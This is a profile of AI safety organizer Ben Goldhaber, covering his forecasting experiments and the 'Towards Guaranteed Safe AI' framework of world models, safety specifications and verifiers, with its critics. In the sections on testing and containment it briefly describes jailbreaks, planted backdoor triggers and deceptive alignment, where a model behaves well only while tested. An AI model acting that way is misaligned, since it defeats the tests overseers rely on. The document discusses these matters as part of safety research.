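# Ben Goldhaber on guaranteed safe AI, forecasting and research organizations

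## Ben Goldhaber's career and his forecasting work

Ben Goldhaber is an organizer and writer in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He co-wrote the 2024 position paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" and has run programs that give other safety researchers a place to work. He came to the field from forecasting, where people record their predictions and score them for accuracy. He still makes public claims that events can prove right or wrong, so his record is easier to check than most.

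Goldhaber first worked in engineering and operations at startups and technology companies, including Google. In 2018 he and Jacob Lagerros began a forecasting project called Parallel Forecast. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting and builds tools for it, started in 2019. According to an early QURI website, the institute was meant to support future projects by Parallel Forecast and by Ozzie Gooen, a programmer who had made the estimation tool Guesstimate. Gooen ran the institute, and Goldhaber and Lagerros sat on its board. Goldhaber also worked as a strategy engineer at the software company HASH.

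From mid-2023 to early 2025 he directed FAR.Labs, the Berkeley coworking space of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI's profile page, *Ben Goldhaber*, now lists him with the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which plans to help create three to five new organizations a year, according to its job advertisement *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead*. The website of a 2025 summit on guaranteed safe AI calls him a cofounder of QURI and "director of FAR AI". "Cofounder" is defensible, since QURI was created partly to house his project, but "director of FAR AI" is a mistake, because he directed the coworking space and not the nonprofit.

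### Calibration, testing and proof

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. A single outcome can't show this, because if it rains after a 70 percent forecast, the right probability may still have been 60 or 95 percent. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts at 70 percent, chance alone will move her hit rate by about ten percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation), which is as large as the gap between a 70 percent forecaster and a 60 percent one. She needs about 84 forecasts for that gap to equal two standard deviations. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average will also be calibrated, but her forecasts will be nearly useless. Scoring rules therefore reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events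 from unlikely ones.

Forecasting and testing both involve reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. An engineer who tests a sorting program on a thousand lists learns that it worked on those thousand. In formal verification, the engineer instead writes a mathematical specification, for instance that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input, and proves that the program meets it for every possible list.

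The proof covers more cases than any test could, but it is only as good as its specification and assumptions. If the engineer forgets to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. If the proof relies on memory never failing, it gives no protection when memory does fail. These gaps are small for a sorting program, but they grow when the specification is "no serious harm" and the assumptions concern the physical world. Much of the argument over guaranteed safe AI is about how large they become.

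### Predicting a researcher's conclusions

Goldhaber's most thorough forecasting project tested whether a crowd could stand in for a trusted researcher. He reported it in December 2019 with Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Nuño Sempere, in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. The project was inspired by iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal to extend the judgment of a slow, trusted human with many cheaper helpers and then train an AI to imitate the combination. The team wanted a practical version of the first step, without the AI.

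The trusted researcher was Van Nostrand, known for "epistemic spot checks", in which she tests a book's reliability by investigating some of its claims. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe, and added an eleventh about the book's overall reliability. One claim was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favorable to industrialization than the continent's. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate. Her estimates were probability distributions showing where she expected her confidence in the claim to settle after ten more hours of research.

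Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes' work on each claim, and wrote down their reasons. One group had 19 members, whom the team recruited through effective altruism events and forecasting platforms. The other group was made up of online crowdworkers with no known forecasting experience. Nobody knew in advance which claims Van Nostrand would investigate, because she drew them at random, so forecasters had reason to take care over all of them. With enough prize money, random selection could give forecasters reason to be careful about a hundred claims even if a researcher had time to investigate only ten.

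She ended up judging eight of the ten claims in six hours. As she worked, she could read the forecasters' sources and factual arguments, but not their probabilities or opinions. Afterwards she saw those too, and changed none of her answers. She spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the rest a week later, and her answers stayed consistent.

The team scored accuracy with a version of the logarithmic rule, which gives a perfect forecast 0 and penalizes confident errors heavily. The first group's average forecast scored about −0.5, while Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates and the crowdworkers' forecasts both scored about −4. On a yes-or-no question, these scores would correspond to giving what actually happened a probability of 70 percent and 5 percent, respectively (log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.5 and log₂ 0.05 ≈ −4.3), though the comparison is rough because these forecasts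 were distributions.

That is a big difference, but it rests on eight claims, and the two groups' 95 percent confidence bands overlapped for most of the experiment. It is also unclear what the better group contributed. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. The team suggested that one very good participant often went first, or that later participants anchored on the visible average. Another possibility they raised was that the early predictions mostly added uncertainty to estimates that had been too narrow. If this last explanation is right, the crowd was mostly correcting overconfidence in a three-minute guess, which is useful but much less than reproducing a researcher's knowledge.

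To judge cost-effectiveness, the team divided the information the forecasters supplied by their cost, both measured as a share of Van Nostrand's. The forecasters cost 120 percent as much as she did. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, gives the ratio as 73 percent in one place and 72 in another, so they must have supplied a little under nine tenths as much information, and asking Van Nostrand would have been cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the organizers' time, so the true ratio is lower. The team replied that forecasters can work in parallel on far more questions than one person can handle, and that help worth a tenth as much at a hundredth of the cost would still be a bargain. The arithmetic is correct, but the experiment did not produce such a case.

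The paper describes the study as an exploration, not an experiment, and the crowdworkers joined only after the first run had ended. They did not know whose judgment they were predicting and put in less effort, so their poor results are weak evidence about crowdworkers in general. Van Nostrand had read the forecasters' evidence before she judged, which could have pulled her answers towards theirs. The study also measured agreement with her, not historical truth. The paper also raises the concern that the most important questions might be the hardest to hand to outsiders, a problem that better scoring would not solve.

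### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Goldhaber ran a game in which programmers solved mathematical puzzles in relay. The game was meant to provide evidence on "factored cognition", the hypothesis that people (or AI systems) can solve hard problems by breaking them into pieces that someone can solve without knowing the whole. Buck Shlegeris came up with the idea for the game, and the research lab Ought gave input. Goldhaber and Owain Evans wrote it up in July 2020 as *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

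The first player received a problem from the website Project Euler, a shared document and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over, with only the notes and code to work from. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer. A single player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

The 103 volunteers began 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes or about seven turns per problem. That is roughly the time a lone programmer might have needed, although the turns were unevenly spread and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. On another problem, the final answer was off by one part in a hundred million.

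In the discussion under the post, Goldhaber wrote that the result had not been particularly informative about the larger question, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures. The players also had no practice, and he and Evans had not run a proper comparison with people working alone. The practical lesson he drew was that players did best when the previous person had left a clear next step that made sense without the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. When they inherited ten pages of notes, some spent their whole turn reading.

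Goldhaber carried this over to group forecasting. In September 2019 he posted a co-written template for sessions of four to twelve forecasters, which he and his colleagues had been refining on most Sundays for eight months. It adapts the Delphi method, a procedure from the 1950s in which experts make estimates, explain their reasoning and estimate again. Participants first agree on what the question means and forecast alone. Then, mostly by writing silently in a shared document, they consider how often similar things have happened, what the mechanisms of this particular case suggest and what would change their minds. Finally, each makes a new forecast. Short tags mark requests for information or agreement, much as the relay players had labeled their notes. The template included no scores showing that the sessions improved accuracy, though in the group's experience people left understanding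 the question better. Unlike the original Delphi method, the sessions were not anonymous, and the guide mentioned the danger of groupthink.

### Writing questions that measure something

Good forecasts depend on good questions, and in 2019 there were few good questions about AI. *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, a series published that year by Goldhaber and a co-author with the username Terraform, offered a dictionary of terms, a council of experts to settle unclear cases and a free database of 76 questions about AI progress. The advice that came with the database mostly lists mistakes to avoid.

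Some forecasting questions are ambiguously worded. "AGI" means different things to different people, and a question about whether machines beat humans at transcribing speech needs a rule for the case where they win in some settings and lose in others. Other questions resolve correctly but miss the point. A question about whether a government will nationalize an AI lab might resolve yes because the government took over a struggling carmaker with a self-driving division. The outcome may also depend on something irrelevant. For example, how efficiently the best Dota 2 program learns in 2020 could depend mainly on whether OpenAI builds another one. Some questions also reward dishonesty. Forecasters won't be around to be rewarded for correctly predicting that the world ends in 2024, so they do best by giving the lowest probability allowed, whatever they believe.

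Much of this followed a standard from the governance researcher Allan Dafoe. If E is the event people care about and Y is what the question measures, P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) should both be close to 1. Meeting that standard took a lot of work. One database question, on whether a neural network would score 70 percent on a school mathematics exam by 2021, could resolve "yes" in three ways, two of which needed a panel of experts. The amplification team also listed the effort of writing questions among the main obstacles to their method.

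AI has since taken over most of that work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the company FutureSearch in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions in about a week and other agents resolved them several months later. The agents started from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Separate agents then graded each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether another agent could look up the answer. The system kept only drafts with the top grade on all three and removed duplicates, which left about one in nine.

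A human expert checked 100 of the surviving questions and found three that had no valid answer, from which the authors estimate a failure rate of about 4 percent. The rate has been about 8 percent at Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform where people write the questions. The agents that settled the questions made four errors in the same hundred, and the human took 13 minutes to settle each one. The questions also separate good forecasters from poor ones. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29 percent of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who said 29 percent every time would have scored about 0.21.

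The clerical half of the 2019 problem therefore looks close to solved, but the other half is less clear. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and rejected 17 percent as trivial or uninteresting and another 8 percent as flawed, though the AI graders had given all of them top marks. The comparison with Metaculus also makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the system's questions all closed within about three months, leaving little time for a data source to disappear. The questions covered regulation, markets, court cases, diplomacy and the weather, but none of the twelve topic groups was AI progress, where the link between Y and E is hardest to get right and where Terraform and Goldhaber had concentrated their effort.

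### The protectionism forecast

Goldhaber made his best-known prediction about AI politics in January 2023, some weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, he argued that regulation would slow both AI deployment and capabilities research, and would do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

His argument was about class interest. He wrote that governments plan poorly for the long-term general good but respond quickly to certain groups, above all university-educated professionals and managers, who supply most officials, legislators and donors. Earlier automation scares had concerned truck drivers, but ChatGPT let lawyers, doctors and journalists see firsthand that AI might replace them. He expected them to push back through any available channel, including bans on AI in particular professions, stricter occupational licensing, child-protection rules,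 liability for developers, or licenses that favored large incumbents. He did not expect the rules to be well designed.

One commenter objected that AI promised benefits to nearly everyone, that Washington would not hand the lead to China, and that large technology companies could block a law by winning over either chamber of Congress, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy. Goldhaber granted that competition with China might matter but thought the protectionist impulse was stronger. In reply to the last point, he said new laws were unnecessary because agencies could stretch their existing powers, as one did when it halted evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, though the Supreme Court struck down that moratorium in 2021.

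Nearly four years later, his predictions about which kinds of measures would be adopted have held up better than his predictions about their effect. Hollywood writers won contractual limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, and in August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, almost exactly the sort of professional ban he had described. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws, which supports his view that the industry had less political influence than its wealth suggested. But California's governor vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024 after heavy industry opposition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did stretch existing powers, but his successor revoked it in January 2025.

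None of this visibly slowed capabilities research, which was the larger claim. The leading developers kept releasing stronger models at short intervals through late 2026. For example, Bosse and colleagues gathered the background research for their FutureSearch project in October 2025, and before the year ended a new model had appeared that beat the others in their comparison. The commenter who worried about China and the economic stakes has so far been closer to right about the overall outcome.

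The forecast is underspecified by the standards of the 2019 question guide, because Goldhaber gave no date, no probability and no measure of "slow". He called the scenario vague himself. Its wording allows the defense that AI would have spread even faster without the new rules. He would have been right to predict that at least one US state would bar AI from a licensed profession by the end of 2025, but wrong to predict that American developers would release fewer leading models in 2025 than in 2023.

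## The paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" and the community around it

Goldhaber's next large project aimed to get AI developers to estimate the probability that their systems will cause serious harm.

The project grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Goldhaber described its origins the following year in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He was interviewed with Nora Ammann, who had cofounded a research initiative for interdisciplinary work on AI safety. He said that several senior researchers met at the summit and noticed that their separate plans for making AI safe had started to resemble each other. He named David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, and gave Dalrymple particular credit. After talking further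 with Dalrymple, Goldhaber and Ammann concluded that a joint paper could set out where the plans agreed and differed, and might draw in other researchers. They pushed it forward with a series of workshops.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the same account of the summit in its acknowledgments and calls it a key cause of the paper. Of the 17 authors, the paper lists Dalrymple and Joar Skalse of Oxford as lead drafters and six more, including Bengio, Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as core authors. Goldhaber and Ammann are among the nine contributing authors, and the paper adds that they "led the coordination of the project". Goldhaber also named Dalrymple and Skalse as the lead drafters at the end of the interview. The ideas in the paper are therefore mostly other people's, and Goldhaber's part was largely to bring those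 people together and help them work out what they had in common.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" was meant to give seven existing research agendas a shared vocabulary. This was difficult because its authors preferred different methods and the basic design was not new. The paper traces that design to a problem-solving program from 1961. The strictest of the seven agendas is provably safe AI, which Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023. It relies on mathematical proof all the way down to hardware and physics.

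### The case against relying on tests

Developers mostly check a new model by testing it, often with "red teams" who try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such tests find real faults, but argue that a clean result is weak evidence that no faults remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. In the worst case, a model could contain a deliberately planted trigger that testers would have almost no chance of finding.

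A test also covers only the conditions it was run in. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is only probable because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 percent chance of completing its first million without one. Ruling that rate out with 95 percent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result holds only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

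With advanced AI, the gap between testing and use could be much wider. A system with aims of its own might recognize a test and behave well until the test is over, which researchers call deceptive alignment. A powerful system will also change the world around it, and so face situations that nobody could have tested.

Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but engineers could also check their theories against a long record of collapses, and nobody wants to build up a record like that for dangerous AI.

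Ammann gave a hypothetical example of the kind of statement she hoped for: a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in the next ten years, as long as nobody loads it with more than three tons.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

In the paper's Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee, and each has to meet a condition:

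- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It has to reflect how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The **world model** is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI took a given action. It has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of caution.
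- The **verifier** checks the AI against the specification within the world model. It has to deliver a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows.

In operation, the parts fit together like this:

1. An AI system proposes an action, or a policy for choosing actions. It can be any kind of AI, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.
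2. The world model predicts what could follow.
3. The specification marks the unacceptable outcomes.
4. The verifier puts a bound on the probability of reaching one of them.
5. If the bound is below a threshold that people have set beforehand, the action goes ahead. If not, the system blocks it.
6. Monitors then compare events with the world model's predictions. If the two diverge, a more conservative backup system takes over.

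Ammann said the authors differ in how much they emphasize the last step. She also compared the scheme with older proposals for "boxing" an AI, which limited the channels it could act through, for instance by only letting it answer questions. In the paper's scheme, the AI may propose anything, but its proposals have to pass the gate in step 5.

An appendix gives the formal version. A policy π turns every possible history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permitted range.

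The world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than one because people can't reliably put a probability on everything. A modeler may know how often tires burst but have no good estimate of how likely a particular pedestrian is to step into the road. The model can then include both possibilities, that the pedestrian steps out or doesn't, without weighting them, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for each. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but the system will also block more harmless actions.

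The world model is kept separate from whatever picture of the world the AI has learned for itself, so that experts can read it and challenge its assumptions, which they can't yet do with the inside of a neural network. The two are easy to confuse, and Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview, later admitted that he had been somewhat confused about the framework for the first half hour. He asked whether the two models might still share mistakes. Goldhaber expected some overlap, since both would draw on the same body of human knowledge, but thought that a model people could audit would still allow stronger guarantees. That seems right for mistakes an expert would recognize, but an audit gives no protection against mistakes that the experts share.

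Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but the verifier can check one with a few hundred lines of human-written code. An untrusted AI could therefore write the proofs, and people would need to trust only the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) through kinds of automated testing to 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for a human to follow), and they consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At the top level, the designer needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by combining a near-exact model of a car's sensors with a much rougher model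 of pedestrians.

### A car and a double yellow line

Self-driving cars are one of the paper's worked examples, and Labenz described his own version in the interview. A neural network receives camera images and a destination, and proposes to steer, brake or accelerate. The world model uses Newtonian physics to predict where nearby objects will be a few moments later. The specification rules out collisions and violent changes of speed. The verifier runs the proposed action through the world model, and if the result breaks a rule, the car slows down or pulls over.

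Goldhaber agreed with this outline and used it to show why specifications are hard to write. A car should almost never cross a double yellow line, but it should cross one to avoid a person in the road. If the specification forbids crossing, the verifier will reject that swerve, but a specification that permits crossing for a good reason needs a mathematical definition of "a good reason."

The paper's version of the example uses a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some outrank others. Avoiding a person could rank above staying in lane, so the car could cross the line if it couldn't otherwise avoid hitting someone. Suppose a cyclist has fallen in front of the car and braking alone would probably not prevent a collision. On a straight, empty road the verifier can confirm that the other lane is clear and approve the swerve, but on a blind bend it can't, because a cautious world model has to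 allow for an oncoming car. On the bend, both options may injure someone, and the rulebook has to rank one injury against the other.

Labenz also raised this kind of dilemma. Goldhaber answered that the choice belongs in the specification, and that the framework does not determine which choice is correct. Ammann added that the framework's benefit is that people can argue over an explicit text before the car is on the road. This is a reasonable claim about governance, but it does not make the moral question easier.

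Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that disabling a moving car's controller when the verifier rejects a plan would itself be dangerous. Their car therefore has a backup system with fewer requirements and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. If the monitors detect that the main model's assumptions no longer hold, perhaps because of unexpected weather, the backup takes over and brings the car to a safe state.

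Goldhaber believed that the leading self-driving companies already did versions of this, though he gave no details. The paper's other examples vary widely in difficulty. In one, an AI translates a program from C into Rust, and the main requirement is that the new program does the same as the old one. In another, an AI designs geoengineering schemes that provably stabilize the climate without harming ecosystems, which would require far better models of the climate and ecosystems than anyone has.

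### What a proof is worth if the model may be wrong

A simple calculation, offered here as an illustration, shows how much depends on the world model. Let e be the verified risk, meaning the highest possible chance of harm if the world model and the specification are both right. Let d be the chance that at least one of them is wrong. Harm can then come about in two ways. Either both are right and the system is unlucky, which has a probability of at most e, or one of them is wrong, which has a probability of at most d. So

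total risk ≤ e + d.

If the verifier proves a risk of one in a million and there is a 1 percent chance of an error in the model or specification, the proof guarantees a total risk of no more than 1.0001 percent, or about one in a hundred. Proving a risk a thousand times lower would barely change this total, whereas halving the chance of an error would nearly halve it.

The result is an upper bound, since many errors in a model will do no harm. If monitors catch nine out of ten dangerous errors in time, and the backup then works, the bound drops to about 0.1 percent. But somebody has to establish that catch rate, probably by testing the monitors.

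Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote, for a model that may go wrong at any step. If the model's chance of error is at most ε per step, a policy proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 10,000. This is a good reason to approve an AI for a limited period and verify it again before it continues, as they also suggest.

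They also want the world model to include its own uncertainty, so that the verifier takes it into account. In the terms used above, this moves part of d into e, where people can see and debate it. Errors that nobody thought to include stay in d, and a better proof does not reduce them.

### The community

Goldhaber was directly involved in two events. The first was a workshop that FAR.AI, where he then worked, held in Berkeley on 19 April 2024. According to FAR.AI's page on the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, it gathered scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas, and the position paper came out of it. The paper appeared the next month, so drafting was probably well under way before the workshop. The second event, included in FAR.AI's list of *Past Events*, was a broader workshop in Vienna that July, with guaranteed safe AI as one of several topics.

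The second was the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025, which Goldhaber organized with Ammann and Evan Miyazono. By then Ammann had joined ARIA's program on the subject. Miyazono runs Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for writing formal specifications. Researchers, funders and people from industry spent the two days identifying what was holding the field back. Seven of the nine listed speakers had co-written the 2024 paper, so the field's leading figures had changed little in a year.

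Other people ran the regular activities. Orpheus Lummis, an organizer in Montreal, started a monthly online seminar in April 2024, before the paper came out. It was first called the Provable AI Safety Seminars, then adopted the paper's term, "guaranteed safe AI", because it suited the wider range of topics, according to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024).

The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars had a small audience. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, Lummis (2024) reported about 230 subscribers and 490 sign-ups for eight talks, whose speakers included Bengio, Omohundro and Miyazono. The recordings had about 900 views and 76 hours of watch time, or roughly five minutes per view. In a later funding request on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, Lummis put live attendance at 15 to 25 people. The series had received $6,000 for six months of 2024 and nothing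 in the year before the request.

Volunteers kept the seminars going in 2025. The *HΩ 2025 Review* from Horizon Omega, Lummis's nonprofit, reports 289 subscribers but only six talks and 249 sign-ups. Average sign-ups per talk fell from about 61 to about 42. The nonprofit secured funding for the 2026 seminars.

Quinn Dougherty, who has long worked with proof software, launched the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* in July 2024. Goldhaber reviewed the first issue and suggested a metaphor for it. In that issue, Dougherty recalled telling people for years that formal verification was not the answer to AI safety. He found the newer proposals more attractive because they treated safety as a matter of degree, with several imperfect layers of protection. He also thought the position papers needed a roadmap, ideally with estimates of how many people each part would take, and praised Atlas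 Computing for working on one.

The newsletter also covered small working examples, such as a prototype in *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that makes a language model prove its own code safe. The tool finds every call to a potentially dangerous function and generates a condition that the model must prove before making the call. In a case study on file systems, the resulting code provably avoided a common flaw that lets attackers reach files outside the permitted folder. The "world" and the specification in this example are small enough to write down, but for most of what a general-purpose AI might do, they would be far too large.

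A public mailing list, *guaranteed-safe-ai*, connects these activities and had 219 threads by September 2025. Of the latest 30, Lummis had started nine, Dougherty eight and Goldhaber none. This fits Goldhaber's role, since he helped launch the field and left others to maintain it.

The list and the seminars were still active in 2026. On 2 May, in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, Lummis (2026) announced a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on certifying that language models write secure code and avoid catastrophic risks in conversation. It is unclear whether the newsletter continued past 2025. The summit's organizers considered a second meeting for the fall of that year, but their website lists only the first.

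Another seminar from around mid-2026, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Containment Verification*, takes the idea of a gate close to its limit. The speaker, Royce Moon of Enclave Intelligence, assumes that the AI may attempt any action available to it, and verifies the software through which it has to act. The proof holds whether the AI is friendly, hostile or far more intelligent than people, but it does not cover ways of acting that nobody modeled.

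## His strategy for guaranteed safe AI, its critics and the lock bet

A gate that checks an AI's actions works only where people can model the effects of those actions, and nobody can model the whole world. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber proposed starting with the parts that people can already model fairly well, such as software, computer hardware and power grids, and expanding from there. He called this an "oil spot strategy", a counterinsurgency term for securing a few places and expanding the safe area around them.

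He expected benefits early on. Software without exploitable bugs is harder for criminals, or AI systems that have escaped their operators, to attack. If the models and specifications for different domains fit together, each finished one also helps build the next. Nora Ammann said the framework wasn't suited to producing a verifiably safe chatbot. Goldhaber preferred to say "not yet", and hoped that better AI tools would extend the framework to messier areas of human life, though he was unsure they would.

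He was increasingly worried about races between AI developers, and thought shared guarantees could help rivals who distrust each other. Ammann gave the example of a large lab announcing that it has built human-level AI and solved safety. A rival can't tell whether either claim is true, or whether the lab's plans take the rival's interests into account. If the rival can inspect the world model, specification and verifier, it can check the guarantee for itself. That would be an advantage over private test results, but the rival would still need to know that the lab's machines are running the system described in the proof.

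Goldhaber accepted the common criticism that even one domain would take a massive effort. He was more optimistic than the critics because he expected AI to make the work easier and expected the public to want large safety projects as AI made the world stranger. Ammann added that developers have to repeat their tests for each new AI model, but could reuse a world model and improve it over the years.

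Ammann also wanted an "any time portfolio" of safety methods that would be ready at different dates. If a crisis came within a year, society would have to rely on the tests that developers already run. If it came in four or five years, something more ambitious might be available. This position is much more modest than that of *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), whose subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

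### Preparing for better tools

Goldhaber worked out a more detailed plan with Steve Omohundro that summer. He posted a summary of their discussions, *Provably Safe AI*, on the forum LessWrong on 10 August 2024.

They argued that even a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 would be reason to start preparing immediately. They thought a pause in AI development would be unstable, since other countries could carry on and anyone could copy an openly released model. Power grids, phone networks and voting machines were also full of security holes that AI would help attackers find.

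Their main strategic advice was to prepare for the AI tools of the near future rather than put large efforts into building with those of 2024. A software team might spend a year building a system to control an industrial process safely, and two years later an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon if given precise requirements. They also expected governments to act only after something had gone wrong, so they wanted plans ready for when an AI-powered attack made the public demand secure infrastructure.

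Several of the post's 14 projects would supply what an AI prover needs. One is a searchable database of specifications. Another is a set of translators between formal languages, so that a programmer writing verified software in Dafny could use mathematics already proved in Lean. Other projects are demonstrations, such as a small network or camera that is provably secure from the hardware up.

The eighth project is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Designers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, then prove that no mechanical picking can open a particular design. Even this small object would need a model of its mechanism, a definition of the attack and a factory that builds the lock to match the model.

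### Objections and replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked with security proofs in cryptography, doubted that anyone could formalize what matters most in social systems. In an example he quoted from one of his older posts, a man builds an impregnable fortress around his property, and an AI then uses a convincing but false philosophical argument to make him give up his goals. Dai asked whether the man still had secure property rights. A specification would have to define the difference between persuading people and subverting them, and Dai didn't expect philosophers to settle that in time.

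Omohundro replied that society had a more urgent problem, because AI would soon be attacking voting, banking and communications. The defenses would need rules that attackers couldn't exploit, he said, and people could formalize mechanisms such as prediction markets later. Dai answered that a correctly implemented prediction market does nothing about AI-designed bioweapons, so the plan was no alternative to a pause. Omohundro called the plan a first stage. He said he had signed the open letter calling for a pause and would welcome one, but that people would have to use the extra time to develop provable safety. Dai made the stronger case, since Omohundro defended a narrower claim than the one Dai had questioned.

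Dai also warned that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a case that began that same week. The company examined a competitor's verified code for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. It reported that the formal specification had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version, dated 12 August 2024. A complete proof would therefore have shown that the code matched the wrong function. The developers had also told their tools to accept the relevant proof without checking it, so the mismatch went unnoticed. Symbolic Software had a commercial interest in finding fault, but it identified the exact files and the change that introduced the error.

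Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, had declined an offer to co-author "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". He supported the research as part of a varied portfolio, but thought the paper uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. He thought safety was a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the software, and that any world model or specification would miss part of that system. As an exercise, he suggested specifying safety for a biology lab in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on gene editing and biosecurity.

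In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the three components only move the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and examining each one. He is especially critical of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he says would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

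Goldhaber replied to Hatfield-Dodds's comment by quoting a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees. That partly answers the charge of dismissiveness, but it doesn't address the biology lab. Ammann had offered a better answer in the interview, where she said a DNA screener could use a deliberately cautious model that rejects anything it can't clear, and reject less as biology improves. She admitted that a crude model would block all synthesis. The disagreement is then about how much useful research a screener would block at an acceptable level of risk, and neither side gave an estimate.

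Omohundro suggested proving bounds on a program's behavior by tracking intervals guaranteed to contain the true values. Another commenter objected that for a large neural network such as Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, the intervals would grow until the bounds were true but useless, like the statement that a probability lies between 0 and 1.

Omohundro illustrated the problem with the function f(x) = x − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic finds the lowest possible result by subtracting the highest value from the lowest, and the highest result by doing the reverse:

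[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

The true answer is always 0. The method gives a wide interval because it calculates as if the two x's could be different numbers. If a program then repeatedly subtracts the result from itself, the interval doubles in width at every step. After 30 steps it is more than a billion wide, though the true answer is still 0.

Cutting [0, 1] into ten pieces and treating each separately tightens the bound to [−0.1, 0.1]. But with 100 inputs, cutting each range into ten pieces would make 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and large networks have many more inputs than that. Tracking how the variables depend on each other can also tighten the bound, but the commenter pointed out that tracking every dependence takes exponential time.

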